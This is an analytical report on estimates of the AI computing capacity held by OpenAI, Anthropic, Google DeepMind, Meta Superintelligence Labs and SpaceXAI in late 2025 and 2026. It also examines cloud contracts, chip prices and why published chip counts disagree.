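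The rest must come from prices or from an error in the memo. At $12 billion a year, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e would cost $1.15 per H100e-hour, 28% less than the roughly $1.60 per hour for OpenAI's 1.74 million. This is plausible because more than half of Anthropic's fleet was probably Trainium2s, whose price includes no Nvidia profit margin. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, though a cloud company may not pass all of that saving on to its customers.

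If Anthropic had paid the same price as OpenAI, $12 billion would have rented only about 860,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The memo may also have counted total power rather than IT power, or capacity that Anthropic wasn't yet paying for. The spending figures therefore suggest that Anthropic's true number is more likely below 1.19 million than above it. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, even though their intervals overlap.

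### Do models that run in someone else's cloud count?

Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI treats this business differently for OpenAI and Anthropic because the two labs account for it differently.

OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from these products and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI thinks its 1.9-gigawatt estimate for OpenAI probably excludes those chips. Including them might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and Epoch AI gives 50% as an upper bound. The case for including them has weakened since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, because OpenAI no longer gets a share of this revenue. OpenAI has also never been able to switch the chips to its own research.

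Anthropic, by contrast, books all the revenue from customers who use its models through a cloud company. It pays for the chips and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue, so Epoch AI includes these chips in Anthropic's total. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share in 2025. If that was 20–40% of what the customers paid, these sales brought in $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 10% of the total.

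The published totals are therefore not quite comparable. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e is 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. That share falls to about 62% if cloud-hosted models are left out of both totals, and to about 55% if they are included in both. The effect of this accounting difference has probably grown since, because OpenAI calculated in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's accounting rules.

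### What a contract's headline value leaves out

The headline value of a cloud contract is a total over several years. To estimate a lab's compute from it, an outsider also needs to know how long the contract lasts, when the chips come online, and how much of the total the customer can decline.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta is a good example because CoreWeave's accounts show how much of it had started. CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal worth "up to" $14.2 billion through the end of 2031, with an option for Meta to expand it. Spread evenly, that is about $2.3 billion a year, which would rent almost 200,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, a typical price for a long contract.

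CoreWeave earned about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45% of that, another for 20%, and no other customer for more than 10%. Epoch AI concludes that the first two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid at most $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year. That is about a third of the contract's average rate and enough for fewer than 70,000 H100e. If Meta was instead the 20% customer, it could have been paying $1.6 billion a year.

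The same percentages limit estimates of OpenAI's rentals. By autumn 2025 its contracts with CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion, but 20% of CoreWeave's revenue was only $400 million a quarter. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that paid for about 110,000 H100e, around 6% of OpenAI's fleet.

CoreWeave signs up for power well before it can use it. On its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), it reported 590 megawatts running and 2.9 gigawatts under contract. A year later it had about 1.7 gigawatts running, so at least 1.2 gigawatts of the power it had contracted by September 2025 was still not in use. Its total contracted power had grown to more than 4.6 gigawatts.

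### Can OpenAI's gigawatt deals be added up?

OpenAI's largest deals are measured in gigawatts, and they overlap. OpenAI announced a plan with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of systems, with the first phase due in the second half of 2026. Fortune (2025) reported a deal with AMD for roughly six gigawatts. According to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026), OpenAI leased the campus from SoftBank's energy company in August 2026. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the lab has already secured more than the 10 gigawatts it had promised to secure in the United States by 2029.

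These four figures add up to 36 gigawatts, about 19 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but they may overlap. The Nvidia and AMD deals are for chips, the campus is a place to put chips, and the 10 gigawatts in the United States is the total OpenAI has secured there. One gigawatt of Nvidia chips on the new campus could count towards three of the four figures.

Chips can start running long after a compute deal is announced. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that, under a November 2026 contract, the neocloud TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years, with the first due in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. The contract covers about 8% of the six gigawatts that OpenAI and AMD announced more than a year earlier, and TensorWave is the first neocloud they have publicly named as a provider under that partnership. The companies didn't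 disclose the price, so outsiders can't use the contract to check what OpenAI pays.

OpenAI's spending plans are also hard to use. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, but a presentation from July put the figure at $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, notes that the later figure also covers "infrastructure", so the two may not measure the same thing. Under either total, most of the spending would come after 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the larger total implies an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

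### Why Colossus 1 costs so much

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025.

At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $15 billion a year would pay for about a million H100e. Colossus 1 has only about 280,000, so if Anthropic were paying for that site alone, the price would be about $6.10 per H100e-hour. SpaceX hasn't disclosed how much of Colossus 2 is included, so the total could be anywhere from about 280,000 to about a million H100e.

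Another SpaceX contract narrows the range. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic pays the same rate, it gets about 380,000 H100e, including roughly 100,000 in Colossus 2. Google and Anthropic would then both be paying more than twice the usual price for a long contract, presumably because few sellers had so many chips ready. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

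Applying ordinary rental prices to Anthropic's 2026 spending would therefore overestimate its compute by several hundred thousand H100e. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including up to $2.5 billion for SpaceX. The remaining $3.5 billion would rent 0.9 to 1.4 million H100e, depending on whether Anthropic paid OpenAI's price or the $1.15 calculated above. Adding 280,000 to 380,000 from SpaceX gives a total of 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e in mid-2026.

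Counting compute site by site gives a similar total. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier's Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding that and Colossus 1 to the 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives almost 1.7 million, excluding any new chips from Google, CoreWeave or other Amazon sites.

### How much do they have in late 2026?

Nobody has published a full estimate for either lab since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters expected each lab to reach 5–6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026.

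That would give OpenAI 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts of new capacity. If all of it went to Blackwells, the table of power per chip implies a total of about 5.2 to 6.7 million H100e. OpenAI's planned $50 billion of spending implies a figure within that range. If spending grows steadily, it would reach a rate of about $83 billion a year by the end of December, enough to rent 5.6 million H100e at $1.70 an hour each.

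But rents have risen in 2026. CoreWeave told analysts that its prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips cost 30–50% more than in the spring. If OpenAI paid these increases on everything it rents, its spending would cover only about 4.1 million H100e. It probably didn't, because long contracts usually fix the price, so the effect depends on how much of its capacity is new. All of this evidence is consistent with a total between 4 and 7 million H100e.

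The chip mix is also less certain than it was in 2025. OpenAI has agreed to use AMD's chips, Amazon's Trainium and a custom chip from Broadcom. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon, which is investing $50 billion in OpenAI. Once non-Nvidia chips make up a large part of OpenAI's fleet, Nvidia's sales mix will no longer be enough to convert OpenAI's gigawatts into chip counts.

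Anthropic would have to quadruple its power from 1.4 gigawatts to reach 5–6 gigawatts, and its known deals for 2026 don't add enough. Even if every chip arrives on time, the gigawatt of Trainium chips from Amazon, the gigawatt of TPUs from Broadcom and about 0.35 gigawatts at Colossus 1 would bring it to only about 3.8. The rest would have to come from Google, CoreWeave, SpaceX's Colossus 2 or contracts that aren't public.

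The known deals would bring Anthropic's total to at least 3.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and more if Amazon supplies the newer Trainium3. About 1.4 million H100e of that total would be TPUs that Anthropic buys from Broadcom instead of renting. Its cloud bills will therefore no longer cover all the chips it uses, so an estimate based on rent alone will be too low.

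## How much compute do the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX get?

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had about 1.6 million H100e, Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1 million and SpaceXAI about 615,000. The Google and Meta figures are much less certain than the SpaceX one. Those two companies divide their chips among teams internally, so outsiders have no cloud bills or rental contracts to follow. SpaceX kept almost all of its AI chips at two sites near Memphis, and only its lab used them until May 2026.

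### Who else uses the parent's chips?

Google owned about 5 million H100e, nearly three times what OpenAI rented, but much of that never reaches DeepMind. The *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lists four competing uses for its AI computing capacity: DeepMind's frontier models, Google's own services such as Search and YouTube, cloud customers, and side businesses such as the self-driving company Waymo. Some cloud customers, including Anthropic, are DeepMind's rivals. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Fortune (2026) that Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects in 2023, which was one reason it merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain.

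At Meta, the main use competing with the lab for chips is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each person sees. Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs, and they support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. They are built on the transformer, the same design as chatbots, and run on the same kinds of chips.

It is also hard to separate a lab's work from the rest of the business. Google has used Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to match advertisements to searches, and the compute for that could count as DeepMind's or as advertising. Epoch AI counts compute used for research, training and running a lab's models, but not for core business uses such as ad recommendation. It relies on the wide intervals around its estimates to cover the doubtful cases.

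### Where DeepMind's 46% comes from

Epoch AI multiplies Google's stock by the share that is running and the share that DeepMind gets:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.01 to 2.55 million. The 69% reflects a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. It is lower than the worldwide 80% because Google's stock grew faster in 2025. In a rougher calculation in May, Epoch AI put Google's running stock at around 4 million H100e. If DeepMind had 46% of that, it would have 1.84 million, more than OpenAI's 1.74 million.

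The 46% comes from splitting Google's compute into a cloud half and an internal half and estimating DeepMind's part of each:

(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

Only the 50% figure is based on a company statement. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its machine-learning compute would serve Google Cloud in 2025. She told investors to expect "just over half" for 2026, and in March she repeated this as "approximately half or just over half" (Alphabet, 2026).

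Ashkenazi didn't specify whether she was measuring chips, power or money. Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that half of *capex* goes to Cloud. Ashkenazi also said that Alphabet mostly uses TPUs internally, so Cloud customers presumably get most of the Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's GB200 costs about 1.8 times as much per hour to own and run as a TPUv7 of similar speed, so half of the money would buy Cloud less than half of the compute. But even if Cloud had only 40% of the compute, DeepMind's overall share would rise only from 46% to 48%.

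The 35% covers Gemini models that Google runs for business customers, which it counts as part of Cloud. The rest of the cloud half goes to customers who rent chips or run other companies' models. Epoch AI reasons that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and that Anthropic used under 1 million H100e to run its models for all its users. Google's business customers therefore probably needed well under 1 million, which is consistent with the roughly 600,000 that 35% of the cloud half comes to. Alphabet has disclosed that customers were processing over 10 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute through direct access to its models. Outsiders can't convert that into chips without knowing how many tokens a chip handles, which probably changed quickly in 2025, since Google's cost of serving Gemini fell by 78% that year.

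The weakest input is DeepMind's 57% share of the internal half, which has a range of 40–80%. Each ten points of error moves the estimate by about 170,000 H100e. The share could be lower because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's and presumably needs a great deal of compute. It could be higher because SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of *all* Google's compute. None of that training belongs to Cloud, so it would fill 80% of the internal half and leave a fifth for advertising, Search, YouTube, Waymo and the consumer version of Gemini together. Adding business customers' Gemini use to SemiAnalysis's figure would give DeepMind at least 57% of Google's total compute, or almost 2 million H100e. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the division of Google's compute into internal and Cloud halves is wrong.

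### Testing the estimate against Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet reports an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities" that consists largely of DeepMind's costs. Its *FAQs and General Information* defines the line as mainly shared AI research and development, including the cost of developing its general AI models. The line also includes philanthropy and some legal and personnel costs. It totaled $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI research had reached an annual rate of $15–20 billion by December 2025.

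Some of that money pays researchers rather than running chips. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research budget on compute in 2025, or 42%. If DeepMind's proportion was similar, it spent $6.3–8.4 billion. DeepMind uses mostly TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks an H100e costs it under $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year:

$6.3–8.4 billion ÷ $8,760 ≈ 720,000–960,000 H100e

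This estimate covers only research and training. Epoch AI's allocation gives DeepMind about 975,000 H100e of the internal half, but that compute also has to run Gemini for consumers, and the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. The accounts therefore suggest that 57% is too low, but they are weak evidence, because the estimate falls to 570,000 H100e if only a third of the $15 billion was spent on compute.

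Google hasn't published how its compute was split between Cloud and internal use at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind had between 25% and 75% of the total, which gives 420,000 H100e with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000. It calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". DeepMind's compute therefore appears to have nearly quadrupled in 2025 mostly because Google's whole stock grew.

EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Pichai said DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on Google's compute, even if that reduces short-term cloud sales, but gave no figure for its share. This priority makes DeepMind unlikely to lose chips to cloud customers, but it doesn't show how many chips DeepMind requests.

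### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The calculation for Meta has the same structure, with rented chips added at the end:

(2.31 million × 0.74 × 0.52) + 91,000 ≈ 980,000 H100e

Epoch AI publishes a slightly higher median of 996,000, because the median of a total estimated from many random draws needn't equal the sum of its parts' medians. The 90% interval is 606,000 to 1.64 million.

Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the 52%, the share of Meta's running chips that go to the lab instead of to recommender systems. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business", but the lab could still have received more than half of the chips, because core business includes non-AI spending. For example, if 70% of capex went to AI, 51% went to core business, and the 30% that wasn't AI was all core business, that would leave 21% for recommender systems and 49%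 for generative AI. The lab would then have had 70% of the AI spending. If nearly all of Meta's capex was for AI, however, the lab had less than half of the AI spending.

Analysts' estimates are closer to an even split. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommender systems took 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that the lab got about half of the compute Meta added in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's AI teams had about 248,000 of the 562,000 H100e running at the end of 2024. Adding half of the 1.16 million that started running in 2025 brings the lab to about 830,000, or 48% of the total.

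Meta's disclosures are more useful for 2024 than for 2025. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models, about 18% of the chips it had running, so the lab's share was probably at least that high. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", which outsiders can't convert into a number.

Rented chips mattered little at the end of 2025, but they will matter a lot for 2026. Meta had signed cloud contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that were together worth roughly $7–8 billion a year. Most of this capacity probably hadn't started, so Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that Meta was renting nothing and otherwise assumes it was spending $0.5–3.5 billion a year. At the price Epoch AI uses, $1.34 per H100e-hour, the full contracts would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e. Epoch AI assigns all rented chips to the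 lab, which is a reasonable simplification for 91,000 but would need better evidence for 600,000.

The inputs to the two estimates vary a lot in quality:

| Input | DeepMind | Meta's lab | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the parent owns | 4.98 million | 2.31 million | Suppliers' revenue, market research |
| Share running | 69% | 74% | Judgement, from installation times at CoreWeave |
| Cloud's share of compute | 50% | – | Company statement |
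| Lab's share of the cloud part | 35% | – | Judgement |
| Lab's share of the rest | 57% | 52% | Judgement, with some analysts' estimates |
| Chips rented from others | – | 91,000 | Reported contracts, judgement about start dates |

### Counting SpaceXAI's chips from its buildings

SpaceXAI's main sites are Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e, according to company statements. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, or about 278,000 H100e, bringing the total for both sites to about 554,000 H100e.

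The main uncertainty is when the chips started running. Epoch AI tracks construction with satellite images and estimates that Colossus 2 still had only its first phase in January 2026. It thinks a second phase of 110,000 Blackwells was running by April, and gives a one-in-three chance that some of those chips had started by the end of December 2025.

SpaceX's reported computing capacity, 1.0 gigawatts on 31 March 2026, provides a check. At the power per chip that Epoch AI uses in its estimate for OpenAI, the two sites would need about 830 megawatts with the second phase and under 600 without it, so the second phase must have been largely in place by then. The remaining gap may exist because SpaceX included cooling or because a Blackwell needs more power than its server's specification implies. At the 2,900 watts per Blackwell that Oracle's Abilene site suggested, the two sites with the second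 phase would need 1.02 gigawatts. If Blackwells do need that much, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is too high.

SpaceXAI also used chips elsewhere. It trained an earlier model, Grok 2, on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and may have kept them. SpaceX's stock-market filing shows that its AI division spent about $1.8 billion more on "infrastructure" and cloud computing combined in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that these other chips amount to 30,000 to 120,000 H100e, with a median of 61,000. Adding the median to the 554,000 gives the 615,000 in Epoch AI's published table, which has an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The model run in its documentation gives 635,000, probably because it includes the chance that the second phase started early.

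### What SpaceX's rentals leave for its own lab

In 2026 the number of chips at Colossus stopped being a good measure of how many SpaceXAI uses. By the middle of the year the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, roughly two and a half times as many as in December 2025, but Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1 and perhaps 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

Google rented about 280,000 more H100e starting in October. The AI start-up Reflection pays $150 million a month, which at Google's price would rent about 45,000 H100e. Subtracting all of these from the mid-year total leaves SpaceXAI with about 700,000, not much more than it had at the end of 2025.

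SpaceX has probably added chips since then. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would leave the lab about 1.4 million after the same deductions. SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor in 2026, and the two teams develop models together, so Epoch AI will probably count their compute together.

Google may be renting chips from SpaceX for its cloud customers rather than for DeepMind. EconoTimes reports that Google had leased short-term capacity over the previous year to help some of those customers.

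### The five labs at the end of 2025

Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's stock, guessed shares |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
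| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's stock, guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements, satellite images |

Together the medians come to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably running worldwide.

The estimates in the table are too uncertain to show which lab had the most compute. If their errors are independent, OpenAI has more compute than DeepMind in only about 60% of random draws from the two intervals. The order of the labs in the middle is also uncertain. DeepMind has more than Anthropic in about 80% of draws, and Anthropic has more than Meta's lab in just under 70%.

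OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain, as is SpaceXAI's fifth place, although the low end of the interval for Meta's lab falls within SpaceXAI's interval. Meta's lab was very unlikely to be first, because all the chips Meta had running, including those that recommend videos and advertisements, came to about 1.72 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI had.

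## Why do the published estimates disagree?

Published estimates of a company's AI chips disagree mostly because they count different things. The widest gaps, often twofold or more, come from comparing the chips a company owns with the chips its AI lab uses, or chips ordered with chips delivered. Estimators are also unsure about prices and market shares, but errors in these usually change a count by about 25%.

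### Microsoft's Hoppers in 2024

Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hoppers in 2024. Epoch AI thinks that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, and Microsoft's 21% share of those comes to about 570,000. Nvidia's own count helps to test both estimates. Nvidia (2025) reported in a slide at its March 2025 conference that the top four US cloud companies took 1.3 million Hoppers in 2024. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) lists the four as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

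| Company | Omdia | Epoch AI's share × 2.7 million | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 567,000 | – |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 216,000 | – |
| Google | 169,000 | 216,000 | – |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 135,000 | – |
| All four clouds | 975,000 | 1.13 million | 1.3 million |
| Meta | 224,000 | 297,000 | – |

If Nvidia's count is right, both estimates for the four clouds are too low, Omdia's by 25% and Epoch AI's by 13%. Epoch AI adds a few per cent to account for the hyperscalers' discount, but this closes only part of the gap between its estimate and Nvidia's count.

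Omdia's figures appeared in mid-December 2024, and Epoch AI suspects that they cover only part of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, a table of quarterly sales, shows that Nvidia sold about 75% of the year's H100s and H200s by the end of September. Omdia's 975,000 is also 75% of Nvidia's 1.3 million. If Omdia's data did stop in September, Microsoft bought about 650,000 Hoppers in the full year, more than either estimate.

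The estimates may also differ because Omdia counts chips later than Nvidia does. Omdia bases its estimates on capital spending, server shipments and supply-chain intelligence, according to the *Financial Times* report reproduced in Today in the Markets' *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*. A server ships some time after Nvidia books the sale of its chips. If Omdia's count ran a quarter behind Nvidia's sales, it covered about 2.4 million chips, and 21% of those is 507,000, within 5% of Omdia's figure for Microsoft. But a one-quarter delay lowers the total by only a tenth, so it can't explain the whole gap between Omdia's count for the four clouds and Nvidia's.

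The weakened H20 also belongs to the Hopper generation, and some counts include it. In January 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would make 773,000 Hoppers in the first quarter and 811,000 in the second, about 1.58 million in total. That is 32% more than the 1.2 million H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's table for those six months. Including the table's 363,000 H20s raises Epoch AI's count to 1.56 million and reduces the difference to about 1%.

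### Did Meta plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers?

Epoch AI writes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips in 2024, while Omdia estimates that it bought 224,000. If Epoch AI is right about the plan, either Meta fell far short of it or Omdia's estimate is a third too low.

In March 2024, Meta (2024) wrote that its infrastructure would include 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, within a total equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s. These figures describe Meta's whole fleet, part of which already existed. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) correctly reported that Meta planned "to have" about 350,000 H100s. Other outlets reported the figure as a planned purchase, as in SiliconANGLE's *Meta plans to buy 350K Nvidia GPUs to build artificial general intelligence* (2024).

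*Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Omdia's estimate that Meta obtained about 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2023. Meta therefore needed about 200,000 more in 2024 to reach 350,000. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 for 2024 is 12% higher than that, so it is roughly consistent with the 350,000 total.

The rest of Meta's target also matches Omdia's count. Omdia counted 173,000 AMD MI300 chips at Meta in 2024, worth about 228,000 H100e. Adding 350,000 H100s gives 578,000, which fits Meta's target of "nearly 600,000". Meta never confirmed that it reached the target, so this shows only that Omdia's count agrees with the plan.

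Epoch AI's figure for Meta is now the only one that doesn't match. Buying 200,000 to 224,000 Hoppers would give Meta 7–8% of 2024 sales, but Epoch AI uses 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Meta may have bought more than it planned, or spent more of its money on Blackwells and networking. If it did neither, 11% was too high for 2024.

### What changed after the 2024 estimates

Epoch AI published an earlier estimate of chip ownership in October 2024, covering Nvidia chips sold from early 2022 to July 2024. Voronoi charted the results for each company. The last column below applies Epoch AI's 2026 inputs, meaning its quarterly sales table and its shares for 2024, to the same period:

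| | October 2024 estimate (H100e) | With the 2026 inputs (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold | about 3 million | about 2.9 million |
| Microsoft | 660,000 | about 580,000 |
| Meta | 400,000 | about 300,000 |
| Amazon | 290,000 | about 220,000 |
| Google, including TPUs | 1.24 million | about 750,000 |

The estimate of Nvidia's total hardly changed, even though the 2024 method was much cruder. It assumed that every Nvidia chip sold from 2023 onwards was an H100 and that the price was between $20,000 and $40,000. The estimates for individual companies fell more, because Epoch AI now sets aside the weakened chips for China, about 8% of the total, before dividing up the rest, and uses lower shares for Meta and Amazon.

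Most of the fall in Google's estimate comes from its TPUs. Voronoi's caption gives Google 320,000 TPUs, but it seems to have swapped the TPU and Nvidia figures. According to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*, Epoch AI had put the TPUs at 600,000 H100e or more. If the two figures are swapped back, the TPUs come to about 920,000 H100e, compared with about 530,000 in Epoch AI's 2026 table for the end of July 2024.

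Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of Google's TPUs combined production volumes estimated by the research firm TechInsights with a SemiAnalysis report that the TPUs drew more than a gigawatt in September 2024. Epoch AI converted the gigawatt to about 650,000 H100e by assuming that all TPUs were as efficient as the TPUv4. The 2026 table, which starts from Broadcom's revenue, also reaches 650,000 by the end of September 2024, so the production volumes probably pushed the 2024 estimate too high. The 2026 table also leaves out TPUs that Google received before November 2022, which explains some of the difference between the two estimates.

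In November 2024, an independent author estimated online that Microsoft would have 750,000 to 900,000 H100e at the end of that year. Epoch AI's 2026 inputs give about 1.1 million, including AMD chips. The earlier estimate started from Meta's target of 600,000 and raised it by 25–50%, partly because Bloomberg data then attributed 15% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 13% to Meta. Bloomberg's later figures were 19% and 9.3%, which means Microsoft bought about twice as much from Nvidia as Meta did. The ratio of Nvidia revenue was also the wrong multiplier because Meta's 600,000 included AMD chips.

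The revisions are larger for earlier dates. AI 2027 cites an older Epoch AI estimate that Google and Amazon each had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e at the start of 2024. The 2026 inputs put both below that range, with about 300,000 for Google and about 100,000 for Amazon, not counting Amazon's own chips. AI 2027 relied partly on such ranges to estimate that the world had 4 million H100e at the time. Epoch AI's 2026 table adds up to about 1.6 million for Nvidia and Google chips, which were most of the world's AI chips.

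### $40 billion for 400,000 chips

The *Financial Times*' figures for Oracle's Abilene site, $40 billion for 400,000 GB200s, imply about twice the usual price per GPU.

One possible explanation is that a GB200 contains two GPUs and a CPU, as SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) described it, so Oracle was buying 800,000 GPUs at an ordinary $50,000 each. But the article also gave the site's full power as 1.2 gigawatts. At 2,080 watts each, 800,000 GPUs would need about 1.7 gigawatts before cooling. 400,000 would need 0.83 gigawatts, which leaves a reasonable amount for cooling and other losses.

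The site is therefore consistent with 400,000 GPUs, but the $40 billion figure isn't. Reporters have used "GB200" to mean one GPU in other cases too. For example, Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, which is the normal price of a single GPU in a rack.

### Were 3.6 million Blackwells bought or ordered?

Nvidia's March 2025 slide also listed 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" for the four cloud companies, and NBC Miami (2025) reported that they had bought these. The slide counts dies, and each Blackwell has two, so the figure means 1.8 million Blackwells. In Epoch AI's table, Nvidia had sold only about 720,000 to all its customers by the end of that month.

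The four companies had ordered the chips but hadn't yet received most of them. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025) correctly described the figure as orders, and quoted Huang as saying that it also left out smaller cloud providers and start-ups. The slide's figure is five times the one in Epoch AI's sales data because counting dies doubles the number and counting orders multiplies it by at least another 2.5.

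### How the unit changes the ranking

People who agree on which chips a company has can still disagree about the size of its fleet, because they may measure it by number of chips, speed, power or memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's table, Google received about 2.7 million TPUs between late 2022 and September 2024. Almost three-quarters were v5es, small chips built mainly for inference. The table below compares this fleet with 700,000 H100s, roughly the equivalent of Microsoft's Nvidia chips by then if its share was 21%. The speeds and power come from Epoch AI's data, and the memory bandwidths from the makers' specification sheets.

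| Measure | Google's TPUs, as a number of H100s | Larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 650,000 | The H100s |
| 16-bit speed | 690,000 | Nearly equal |
| Memory bandwidth | about 930,000 | The TPUs |
| Chip power | 1.1 million | The TPUs |

The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but the TPUv4 runs at the same speed in both. A TPUv4 therefore counts as 0.28 of an H100 in 16-bit and only 0.14 in 8-bit. Epoch AI used 16-bit speed in 2024 and now uses 8-bit speed, so Google's older TPUs count for more in its older estimates.

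Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits inference because the chip has to read through the model's parameters for each token it generates. The TPUv5p has 46% of an H100's calculating speed but about 83% of its bandwidth, so a fleet with many v5ps looks larger when measured by bandwidth than by calculating speed. The v6e, which Google mostly bought in 2025, has 93% of an H100's speed but only about half its bandwidth. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, which depends more on calculating speed.

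Ranking fleets by power favours inefficient chips. A v5e uses about a third of an H100's power and provides a fifth of its speed.

### Google's TPUs in 2026

Bank forecasts also differ from Epoch AI's estimates for this year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Second-quarter shipments were therefore about 485,000. If Broadcom shipped no more than that in the first quarter, it had shipped at most 1.8 million this year by the end of September.

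Morgan Stanley's wafer forecast from May implies about 3.3 million Broadcom TPUs for the year. To reach that number, Broadcom would need to ship 1.5 million in the last quarter, almost twice as many as in the third. But Morgan Stanley may not have allowed for packages that fail. If 80% of packages work, the forecast wafers would produce about 2.6 million TPUs, and Broadcom would need to ship about 850,000 in the last quarter. Chips are also sold several weeks after they enter packaging, so some chips from the year's wafers will be sold in 2027. The gap between Morgan Stanley's and Epoch AI's estimates may therefore be much smaller than it looks from their headline numbers.

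### Which causes produce the largest gaps?

The table sorts the causes by the size of the gap in one example of each:

| Cause | Example | Larger figure ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership or use | Google owned 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million | 3.2 |
| Orders or deliveries | The four clouds' Blackwell orders and all Blackwell sales by March 2025 | 2.5 |
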